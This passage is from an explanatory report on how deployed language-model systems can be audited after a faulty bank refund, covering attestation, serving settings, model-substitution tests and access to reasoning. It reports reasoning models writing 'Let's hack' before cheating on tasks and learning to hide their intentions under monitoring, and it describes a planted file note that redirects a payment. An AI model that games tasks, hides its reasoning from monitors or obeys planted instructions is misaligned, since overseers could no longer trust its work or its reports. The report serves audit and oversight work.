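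The design also makes it hard for an attacker who has broken into one machine to steer a particular person's requests to it. The routing information doesn't identify the user, and a relay run by another company hides the device's IP address. The device also encrypts each request so that only a few of the machines can decrypt it.

Apple left remote logins and general-purpose logging out of these machines. The only logs and metrics that can leave are those Apple specified in advance. A machine deletes the user's data after replying and changes its storage encryption key at every restart. Before a server enters service, Apple takes high-resolution images of its components, seals it and activates a tamper switch, then checks it again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. An independent auditor reports every quarter on the controls over this preparation, but Apple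 says the auditor gives no assurance about the AI services themselves.

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple makes the chip, certifies it and writes the software that checks the certificate.

According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, some requests now run on Google's cloud, on machines with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and a Google security chip. For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors, so a false signature from one vendor should not be enough to pass. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google also built open-source software for the host machines, which outsiders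 can inspect. Apple still decides which software its devices trust. It also announced that the full protections would arrive gradually over the summer, so an auditor investigating a request from June would have to find out which protections were working that day.

### Who does the checking at Google and Meta

In Google's Private AI Compute, a similar service for phones, Google checks the server's attestation report instead of the phone doing so. The phone trusts a public key built into its software. Google's key store will use the matching private key only for a server that holds a token from Borg Prime, the system that schedules tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation report.

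Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue administrator, but that Google as an organisation could expose users' data, for example by having Borg Prime issue false tokens to an altered server. They considered some power of this kind unavoidable because Google also builds the chips that run the model. Their review took 100 person-days and excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform under the servers. Google describes the review as a first step and plans to add more attestation that outsiders can verify.

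In Meta's service, the phone does the checking, against a log that another company, Cloudflare, maintains. The log is an append-only list without a Merkle tree, the structure of linked hashes that many such logs use. Researchers can examine the programs, but Meta keeps the model weights and system prompts private and logs only their hashes. A user who reads the log therefore learns only that the prompt changed. If Meta later handed over the prompt it had used on a certain day, an auditor could use the hash to confirm that it was the right one.

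### An audit that neither side can rig

Attested hardware can also help audit a system before it goes live. If the auditor shares the test questions, the developer might train the model on them, but if the developer shares the weights instead, it risks losing control of them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) put the questions and the weights inside an enclave, where neither side can read the other's material.

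The enclave starts from a published software image, creates a key pair and publishes a signed report containing the public key. After the developer and the auditor have both checked the report, the developer encrypts the model with the public key, and the auditor does the same with the test program and the questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious code from either side cannot alter the result, and releases only a single overall score. A signed statement in a public log links the score to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.

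Later, when a user sends a prompt, an enclave checks that its loaded model has the logged hash. It then signs a statement that links the prompt, the reply and the score. With such a statement for the refund conversation, the bank could show whether the tested model had produced the stranger's account number. The user could also give the statement to a regulator as evidence that the test had missed something.

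The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on CPUs in Amazon's cloud. The researchers had compressed the model to save memory, but it was still slow, producing 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU. At those speeds, generating 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours and costs $5.80 in the enclave, compared with about eight minutes and $0.12 on the GPU. The same output costs $2.61 on an unprotected CPU. The paper gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but that ratio matches the cost of the unprotected CPU. By the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

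Most of the difference comes from not using GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expected protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, but noted that such GPUs could not yet work together. Asad and Grunseid have since run models across eight of them, and their results suggest that a tuned version could bring the overhead far below that.

The design's optional first step is weaker. If a model is too large for the enclave, the developer can have an enclave compress it, and the auditor then tests the compressed copy. A signed statement proves that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model correctly answered 51.4% of the questions on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, though some other settings also differed.

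Everyone involved also has to trust Amazon, which makes the enclave. The parties could repeat the audit on hardware from several makers, and each could accept the result from a maker it trusts. But then a flaw in any one of the products could expose the model and the questions.

### Faulty software and stolen keys

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation can verify that the intended software is running, but does not guarantee that it has no vulnerabilities or backdoors. The bank's refund rule, which had no condition on the recipient, would pass every check described above. If the code is published, outsiders who examine it may find such faults. An attested audit adds evidence about behaviour, but only on the questions in the test.

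Attestation also depends on the signing keys staying secret, and physical attacks published in 2025 compromised some of them. Someone with a stolen key could sign a report for software that never ran. Manufacturers can revoke a key once they learn of the theft, and operators can record which chips belong to their service. Meta logs its chips' certificates, and Apple keeps a ledger of the Google hardware it uses, so a report signed with a key stolen from a machine elsewhere should fail the check. These records give less protection against a thief who works for the operator and can reach a listed machine. An auditor who suspects such a theft needs other evidence, such as a check of the model's computation using its outputs.

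### When the operator cannot look inside

Confidential computing stops the operator from reading requests, which also makes it harder for the operator to notice misuse or investigate a complaint. Asad and Grunseid explain that NVIDIA turns off detailed GPU profiling in confidential mode because a profiler could leak protected data. Meta allows no remote logins to its protected machines and lets text logs leave only if they match patterns that engineers have approved in advance as free of user data. Messages from an unforeseen fault may well match no approved pattern, in which case they stay on the machine.

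Some operators have moved part of the monitoring into the enclaves. Google runs its safety filters there, between the model and the user. Meta also hides the size of the traffic to models that classify requests, because the size could reveal the result. These filters can block a reply, but the operator may never learn that one person keeps triggering them.

Sealed systems offer an auditor one advantage. Meta builds its log filters into the measured software, so researchers can check which messages the filters let out. With an ordinary service, an outsider usually has to trust the operator's account of what the logs omit.

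The conflict is milder for the bank if it runs the harness itself. The harness has the customer's message before it enters the enclave and the reply after it comes out, so the bank can keep both without the cloud company seeing either. But if a supplier runs the harness, also inside the enclave, and deletes everything after each reply, as Apple's design requires, the bank would have signed proof of which software handled the refund but no record of the account number that the lookup returned. The bank could avoid this by requiring the supplier's program to encrypt its records for an auditor and send them out before deleting its own copy.

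## Recording how the model was run

A signed report from the hardware can show which serving software a machine loaded on the day of the refund. That software also makes choices for each request, such as which other requests to process alongside it and how to pick each token. The harness sends text and a few settings and gets text back, so the bank cannot learn of these choices unless the runtime layer records them.

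### What the runtime layer decides

Providers often run one model on several kinds of chip. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an engineering article from September 2025, explains that Claude runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, which each need their own optimisations. A load balancer picks a server for each request, and follow-up messages usually go to the same server.

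Besides processing requests in batches, the server may use prefix caching, which stores the intermediate results for an opening that many requests share, such as a system prompt, so the server doesn't have to recalculate them. The provider also chooses the precision, or how many bits the computer uses for each number. Rounding a model's 16-bit weights to 8 or 4 bits, known as quantization, makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its output.

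Finally, the engine uses the scores to choose a token. At temperature zero it takes the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures it draws one at random, often after keeping only the k highest-scoring tokens (top-k) or the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99 (top-p). A seed, the starting number for the random number generator, determines the draw.

The harness can set some of this, and the engine sets the rest. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five fairly small open-weight models on five serving engines and a reference program. They kept the weights, prompts and GPU the same, set the temperature to zero and sent one request at a time. One model correctly answered 78.5% of a set of school maths problems in the reference program but only 61.9% in the Ollama engine.

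Much of that gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama penalised repeated words, and turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added a start-of-text token to every prompt, even in its "raw" mode, and removing the token raised the score by about 7 points. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safety training varied by 8.9 points between engines. A bank that tests its assistant on one engine and deploys it on another may therefore have tested a system that behaves differently from the one its customers use.

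An auditor who wants to repeat a run needs at least these records:

| Record | Why a repeat needs it |
|---|---|
| A hash of the model file, and its precision | One name can cover a 16-bit and a 4-bit version |
| The engine, its version and its optimisation settings | Defaults and caching differ between engines and versions |
| The chip type, the number of chips and how they shared the model | Each arrangement can round numbers differently |
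| The server that handled the request, and any retries or fallbacks | Servers behind one address may have different configurations |
| The exact input tokens | The engine may add tokens that the harness never sent |
| Temperature, top-k, top-p, penalties and length limit | The engine supplies a default for anything the harness leaves out |
| The sampling method and seed | Together they fix the random draw |
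| Whether a repeatable-output mode was on | Without one, other customers' traffic can change the reply |
| The exact output tokens | The auditor needs something to compare the repeat with |

A bank that rents its model cannot fill in most of this table. Pape and colleagues advise such customers to record the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, every parameter they sent and any system fingerprint. The fingerprint is a code that providers can return to show when their configuration has changed. Customers of a routing service, which passes requests to other providers, should also record which provider answered each request. These records may show when something changed, but they are not enough to repeat the run.

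Even researchers, who have good reason to record how they ran a model, often don't publish those details. Among 2,257 conference papers that ran open-weight models locally and released no code, only 36% named the serving engine.

### Different answers at temperature zero

At temperature zero nothing is random, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply. It often doesn't, because computers store only a limited number of digits for each number and round off the rest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company published in September 2025, gives an example with three numbers, 0.1, 10²⁰ and −10²⁰:

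(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is so small next to 10²⁰ that rounding removes it. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers to calculate each score. Thinking Machines Lab found that replies vary mainly because the size of the batch changes. When the batch is large, each GPU core can add one request's numbers from start to finish. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split one sum between several cores and combine their subtotals, which changes the order of addition and can change the score. Many engineers had believed that replies varied because the cores finish in an unpredictable order, but this is not the main cause, since a server that processes exactly the same batch twice gets exactly the same result.

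Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so another customer's traffic can alter the reply that the bank's customer receives, even though none of the other customer's text reaches it. The difference in scores is usually tiny and matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but once one token changes, every later token can change too.

To measure the effect, the lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in how they gave Feynman's birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and 8 "New York City".

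The lab then rewrote the operations that add up numbers so that they added them in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix made the engine slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, standard vLLM produced 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds, while the first repeatable version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42, about 62% longer than the standard engine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, another open-source engine.

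An earlier version of vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a documentation page, described repeatable scheduling on a live server as "almost impossible". By late 2026 vLLM had a mode that avoids the problem by making results independent of the batch. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* labels this mode as beta and lists dozens of models that it works with. The current version of *Reproducibility* guarantees repeatable results only on the same hardware and vLLM version. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode, which also covers temperatures above zero if the seed stays the same. Both modes are off by default.

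The bank has to turn the mode on before anything goes wrong. If it was off on the day of the refund, an auditor who turns it on later will get the same reply every time, but that may not be the reply the customer's request originally produced. The mode makes replies slower, which may be acceptable for an assistant that can move money.

### Anthropic's three serving faults

Most rounding differences are harmless, but mistakes in the same layer can noticeably degrade a model's output. In August and September 2025, three faults in how Anthropic served Claude made some of its replies worse. The Claude Code problems of spring 2026 were not serving faults and did not affect the API.

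The first began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version able to take in a million tokens, and the replies were worse. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change to the load balancer sent more ordinary requests to those servers, and 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some people were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to return to the same server. The share of requests affected on Amazon's cloud service peaked at 0.18%. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished installing it on its own platforms by September 16.

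On August 25 Anthropic introduced a configuration error on its TPU servers. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer to a question in English might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

An earlier workaround had been hiding the third fault. Engineers had added it after noticing in December 2024 that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token on TPUs at temperature zero. The model calculated probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, which removed the correct one from consideration.

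In late August 2025, Anthropic fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround. This exposed a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. It reversed the change on all three models and switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

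Anthropic had checked its releases with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and had tried them on small groups of users first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the scores were noisy. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints seemed contradictory. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's change to the load balancer.

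Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not reported, so the engineers could not examine many of the bad replies they needed to reproduce the bugs. A record of runtime settings might have helped, because a server's name, its chip type and the batch size contain none of the customer's words. With that record, engineers could have counted complaints by server without reading the conversations.

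If the bank's refund had gone through Sonnet 4 on August 31, the model name in its log would have been correct, but an auditor could not have told from it whether the request was one of those sent to the wrong server. Attestation might not have helped either, since those servers were running the software Anthropic intended. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers customers use, which could catch a routing mistake that tests before release would miss.

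### Checking from outside which model ran

Anthropic investigated its own faults and published the results, but a customer who suspects that a provider is quietly running a cheaper model needs a check that doesn't depend on what the provider reports.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a statistical test that needs only the replies. The tester sends 20 to 25 prompts, about ten times each, to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions where both have the same token or character. If k is this count, P the trusted copy and Q the provider, the tester calculates:

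average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × (average k between P and Q)

If both sources are running the same model in the same way, two replies from different sources should be as similar as two from the same source, so the result should be close to zero. The tester compares the trusted copy with itself many times to find out how large a result could arise by chance.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median detection rate was 77.4% across models that the researchers had quantized or watermarked. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The test flagged 11 services as different from the weights Meta had published, when fewer than one false alarm would be expected. The test cannot determine whether a provider had quantized the model, watermarked its output or made a mistake. Liang co-founded Together AI,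 one of the providers that passed, but according to the paper, no provider saw the results before publication.

Such a test would probably miss rare faults. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a sample of 250 replies would have contained about two bad ones. Small changes can also be hard to detect from text. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a simple text classifier perfectly separated a 70-billion-parameter model from its 4-bit version, but scored 0.53 on an 8-billion-parameter model. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

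Another way to compare outputs is to ask for very short answers and look at how often each one appears. The method in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) needs at most a few hundred output tokens per audit, plus a source that the tester trusts, such as the developer's own API. A bank that buys a closed-weight model through a reseller could use this method to check the reseller, but not the developer, because the bank has no independent copy of the model. As *From Models to Services* (2026) explains, a tester without reference weights can only check whether a closed model's outputs have changed from earlier samples. The bank should therefore collect samples when it approves the model, since it cannot collect them retroactively after a complaint.

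Other methods check the calculation itself. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's activations, the internal values it calculates to produce each token. Once every 32 tokens, the software takes the 128 largest values in the last layer, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. It stores these values compactly as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through them. The verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating it, and compares the resulting values with the fingerprint. It rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

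Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software had at most 28 mismatches. Changing the system prompt caused at least 67, even when the change was a short instruction to praise tacos, and using a different model caused at least 125. The method therefore made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues warn that it may not reliably distinguish 8-bit from 16-bit calculation.

The fingerprint proves that the right model processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could generate a reply with a small model, then run it once through the large model to produce a valid fingerprint. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, address this with Token-DiFR, which checks how the provider chose each token. Many engines choose by adding a random number to every score and taking the token with the highest total:

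zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number that the seed determines. The verifier repeats the calculation with the same seed and measures how far the provider's token falls below the verifier's choice. The gap is zero when the two tokens match, as they do for more than 98% of tokens in an honest run. The verifier then averages the gaps over many tokens.

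At a 1% false-alarm rate, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect that the engine was storing its intermediate results in 8 bits, which is a subtler change. On one model, the standard version could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when honest providers used a mixture of chips.

At temperature zero the verifier doesn't need a seed, so a customer can already check a provider of open-weight models this way. But a dishonest provider could run the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

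Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, compares compressed activations and detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. Like TOPLOC, it does not show which model wrote the text, so a provider could generate text with a different model and then run the correct one over it to produce the fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would gain the provider little, because it would still have to run the correct model. However, they note that a single pass over finished text often has three to five times the throughput of generation, so cheating could still save money.

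| Method | What the verifier needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' output test | Replies from the provider and a trusted copy | Less than $1 per audit |
| TOPLOC | Weights, full text and the provider's fingerprints | Provider: 8 bytes and 0.26 ms per token; verifier: 81 ms per check |
| Token-DiFR | Weights, full text, sampling method and, above temperature zero, the seed | Nothing extra for the provider; one pass for the verifier |
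| Activation-DiFR | Weights, full text and the provider's fingerprints | Under half a byte per token on matching chips, and up to 30 bytes on different ones; one pass for the verifier |

Token-DiFR could also help investigate the refund if the bank's model has open weights. An auditor could run the recorded payment request through the model and look at the first wrong digit of the account number. If the gap at that digit is close to zero, the stranger's number came from the model itself. A large gap would point to a fault in how the engine ran the model. A single reply contains too few tokens to reveal subtler faults.

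Later work has tried to make fingerprints harder to fake. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), the provider must commit to a record of the model's internal features before learning which parts the verifier will check. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how much the scores from the provider's run differ from those of the full-precision model.

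Providers of closed models will not share their weights, so *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a zero-knowledge proof, which can establish a fact without revealing the secrets behind it. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. It later sends a reply with a proof that the calculation followed that commitment. The proof is based on random samples of the calculation, and anyone can check it on an ordinary computer.

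The method is still slow. Producing one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, took 450 seconds on a GPU. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in a reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% requires about 6.6 times as much computation per proof, and a provider could still replace an account number without exceeding the limit.

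## Identifying the model and what it was given

An auditor of the refund has to establish which weights produced the payment request and what text the model was given, even if the runtime record is complete. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so whatever it used to pick an account number came from its training or from the text it received with that call.

### Everything the model read

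Builders often assemble the system prompt from a template, so the auditor needs the finished text as well as the template's version. The software may also have added passages from retrieved documents, such as the bank's refund policy. The auditor needs those passages, not just a title or link, because someone may have edited the document since. The auditor also needs the tool descriptions. If the payment tool's description calls a field "account" without saying whose account it means, the model may fill in the wrong one.

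All of this can change during a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, since October 30, 2026, developers have been able to replace the list of tools in a running session of its hosted agent service, and the change can take effect at the next model call. On the same day, the service began shortening older parts of a conversation in the background by default. If the bank saved the input only once per session, its record could be wrong by the second call.

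The provider sometimes assembles part of the input. With OpenAI's API, the harness can send the ID of the previous response, and the service adds the earlier messages. The bank's log of that request would contain an ID in place of most of the conversation. Customers could also store system prompts with OpenAI and refer to them by ID until November 30, 2026, when OpenAI ended this feature. OpenAI told customers to move the text into their own code. A bank that had logged only the IDs should have copied the prompts before the feature ended.

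Filters can change the input or the output. Suppose the bank's privacy filter masks all but the last four digits of account numbers. Two accounts can share those digits, so the model could pick the wrong one even though the lookup was correct. Providers also run filters. OpenAI returns moderation scores for the input and the output if the developer asks. For its GPT-6 Astra model, a separate monitor checks agents' work and can stop a conversation for review.

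### Signed weights and version names

If the bank runs an open-weight model, it has the files and can calculate their hashes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way for publishers to sign a model's files. The publisher lists every file with its hash, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and signs the whole list with one signature. The tokenizer has to be included because it converts text into the numbers the model processes, and a different one would turn the same message into different numbers. NVIDIA signs each model version in this format.

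The signature shows who published the files and that nobody has altered them since. Showing that a server loaded them on the day of the refund also takes attestation or a check of the outputs. If the bank fine-tunes or quantizes the model, it creates new files, which it has to sign itself.

A bank that uses a hosted model gets a name instead of files. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines what such a name promises. Let P_spec(y|x) be the probability that the advertised model gives reply y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) the probability that the service does. An honest service satisfies

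P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x)

for the prompts that customers send. This is slightly too strict, since serving choices also affect replies, and *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that a tester with a single reference copy may mistake such a choice for a different model.

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that a model ID, even an undated one such as `claude-opus-5`, always refers to the same weights and configuration. But the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the ID stays the same. Anthropic considers such a change the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently. Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

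OpenAI has offered dated versions of many models, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only the undated name. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. If the bank's customer had sent a photo of a statement on September 24, an auditor who repeated the request a week later would have tested a system that handled the photo differently. OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations, but it kept the same model names, so a customer who missed the notice could not have learned of the change from the name.

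In an individual draft submitted to the IETF, Sharif proposes that providers sign every output together with details of the model's origin. A provider then could not deny having issued the reply under that model's name. The draft is not a standard, and a bank can't count on receiving such signatures.

### Names that move and models that disappear

Some model names are designed to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's `chat-latest` refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI changed that model on June 24, August 6 and October 7, 2026. If the bank had tested its assistant under this name on August 5 and paid the refund on August 7, its test report and log would both show `chat-latest`, but the test would have covered the previous model. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Google gives two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a "latest"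 name.

Some of Anthropic's older models also have short names that point to the most recent dated version. Anthropic's *Get a Model* describes a call that returns the full ID behind such a name. The harness should make this call when it uses the model and save the ID, because the short name may point to a different version by the time of an audit.

A fixed name is only useful while the provider still runs the model. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Requests to a retired model fail. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on November 30. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised versions, but may give only about two weeks for previews. It can also give less notice for safety or legal reasons. It announced on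 June 11 that it would shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026.

A customer may take more than 60 days to notice a wrong payment and pursue a complaint. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on June 15, 2026, so an auditor investigating a reply from one of the servers misconfigured in August 2025 can no longer test that model through Anthropic's own service. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the versions of Claude they operate, so a model Anthropic has retired is sometimes still available through them.

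Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again at some point. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside evaluators need continued access to superseded models to replicate earlier results. A bank that might need to rerun a request should ask for continued access to the model in its contract.

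Even while the model is available, the auditor may be unable to set the temperature to zero. Anthropic removed the temperature, top-p and top-k settings from the October 21, 2026 version of its API, and earlier versions reject non-default values for recent models. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom values for temperature or top-p either. The auditor can still send the recorded request a hundred times and count how many responses contain the stranger's account number, but only before the model is retired.

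### What hosted services withhold

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In the refund case, this text might include the step where the model chose the account number, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will give it to the bank.

Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that no setting returns the full reasoning. The service returns an encrypted copy and, if the developer asks for one, a readable summary written by a different model. On most recent Claude models summaries are off by default, so a bank that never changed the setting has a blank summary field for the day of the refund. OpenAI also returns reasoning in encrypted form, along with the number of tokens the model used for it. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return log probabilities, which would show how much more likely the model was to produce one digit than another.

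The companies give several reasons. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* mainly cites distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's reasoning without permission. The copy could gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic adds that reasoning can contain private information, which encryption protects if a transcript leaks. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says only that users see summaries "for safety". OpenAI gave more detail when it introduced its o1 models, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the reasoning. It argued that reasoning is informative only if OpenAI doesn't train the model to make that reasoning acceptable to readers, and it didn't want to show users the unaligned thoughts that might result.

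These are fairly good reasons to keep the text from the public. They are weaker reasons to keep it from an auditor who works under a confidentiality agreement and wants the reasoning from one conversation, which is too little to train a rival model on.

The bank should keep the encrypted copy of the reasoning even though it can't read it, because a faithful rerun needs it. On four recent Claude models, the service uses encrypted reasoning only if it is sent from the account that created it or a linked one. If an outside auditor resends the bank's conversation from an unlinked account, the service drops the reasoning without returning an error, and the auditor could easily mistake the result for an exact rerun. Running the test from the bank's own account is safer.

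### How much access an outside audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case that auditors need more than inputs and outputs. It distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers the weights and activations and allows the auditor to fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including its data, code and internal test results.

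They argue that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so an auditor who sees only outputs will miss rare failures. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The point most relevant to the bank is that such an auditor can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. If the assistant refuses a suspicious request, the auditor can't tell whether it would still refuse with a different filter.

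Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run any analysis on the developer's machines without being able to copy the weights. *Attestable Audits* later implemented a version of this for automated tests.

A reply later the same year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides concrete evidence about the system under audit, works for any kind of model and exposes fewer secrets. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. For a hosted model, this holds only if the auditor's requests go through the same servers and filters as the customers' requests. Anthropic's routing fault showed that two customers using the same model name may not get the same service.

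The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since the reply also discusses when auditors need stronger access. The more recent *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) tries to match auditors' access to the conclusions they need to support, and proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor can query several versions of a model, read its reasoning and switch its safety classifiers on and off, but largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. The second level takes months and might cost $1 million or more. It adds internal documents, interviews and a statistical check that the audited model is the one customers receive. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible.

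Charnock and colleagues define three levels of model access, from black-box to white-box, to specify what counts as the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires. They treat information and time separately from model access, because an evaluator who has the weights for three days may find less than one who has ordinary API access for a month. Two outside evaluators, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

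The bank's auditor usually has a customer's access, which is below the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' levels. That access is often enough to establish what happened to one refund, provided the bank kept the inputs. The auditor may need the provider's help to find out why the model produced a wrong number, or how likely it is to do so again.

### Reasoning text as evidence

Suppose the provider does release the reasoning, and it reads, "The note in the file gives a new account number, so I will use that." This is a good lead because the auditor can look for the note. But the model generated this sentence the same way it generated the payment request, and the sentence isn't guaranteed to describe the calculation that produced the number. Reasoning that doesn't mention the note is even harder to interpret, because the note could still have affected the answer.

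An auditor can test this by changing the input. Suppose the harness sends the recorded request 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. If the stranger's number appears in 40 replies with the note and none without, the note clearly influences the model. If the reasoning mentions the note in only 10 of those 40 replies, the auditor knows not to rule it out as a cause in other cases just because the reasoning doesn't mention it. With a hosted model, the auditor would be counting mentions in summaries of the reasoning, and the summarising model could have left some out.

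Reasoning text can still help catch misbehaviour when it is incomplete. OpenAI found that its reasoning models often stated their intentions very clearly, even writing "Let's hack" before cheating on a task, and that a second model could read the text and flag such cases. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. A monitor that misses some cases is still useful if it catches many that would otherwise go unseen, but an auditor deciding who is responsible for $240 needs more certainty about that one case.

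OpenAI also warns that reasoning text can easily lose its value, because a model penalised for bad thoughts can learn to hide its intentions and continue to misbehave. Developers have sometimes applied this pressure by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, describes training runs for recent OpenAI models in which the programs that scored the models' work had access to their reasoning. Anthropic made the same mistake with several models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, but an auditor who plans to rely on reasoning should still ask the provider whether this happened to the model in question. A model's stated beliefs can mislead even its developer, as happened in 2026 in Anthropic's first analysis of an incident.

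Summaries may also help auditors check which hosted model answered. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) uses them this way when auditors can see nothing else of the model's internals.

### The minimum record for the refund

The refund involved at least three model calls, which produced the lookup request, the payment request and the message to the customer. For each call, the bank should save the following in addition to the runtime settings.

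| Record | What it lets the auditor do |
|---|---|
| For open weights: the signed list of file hashes | Confirm that a copy of the model is the same one |
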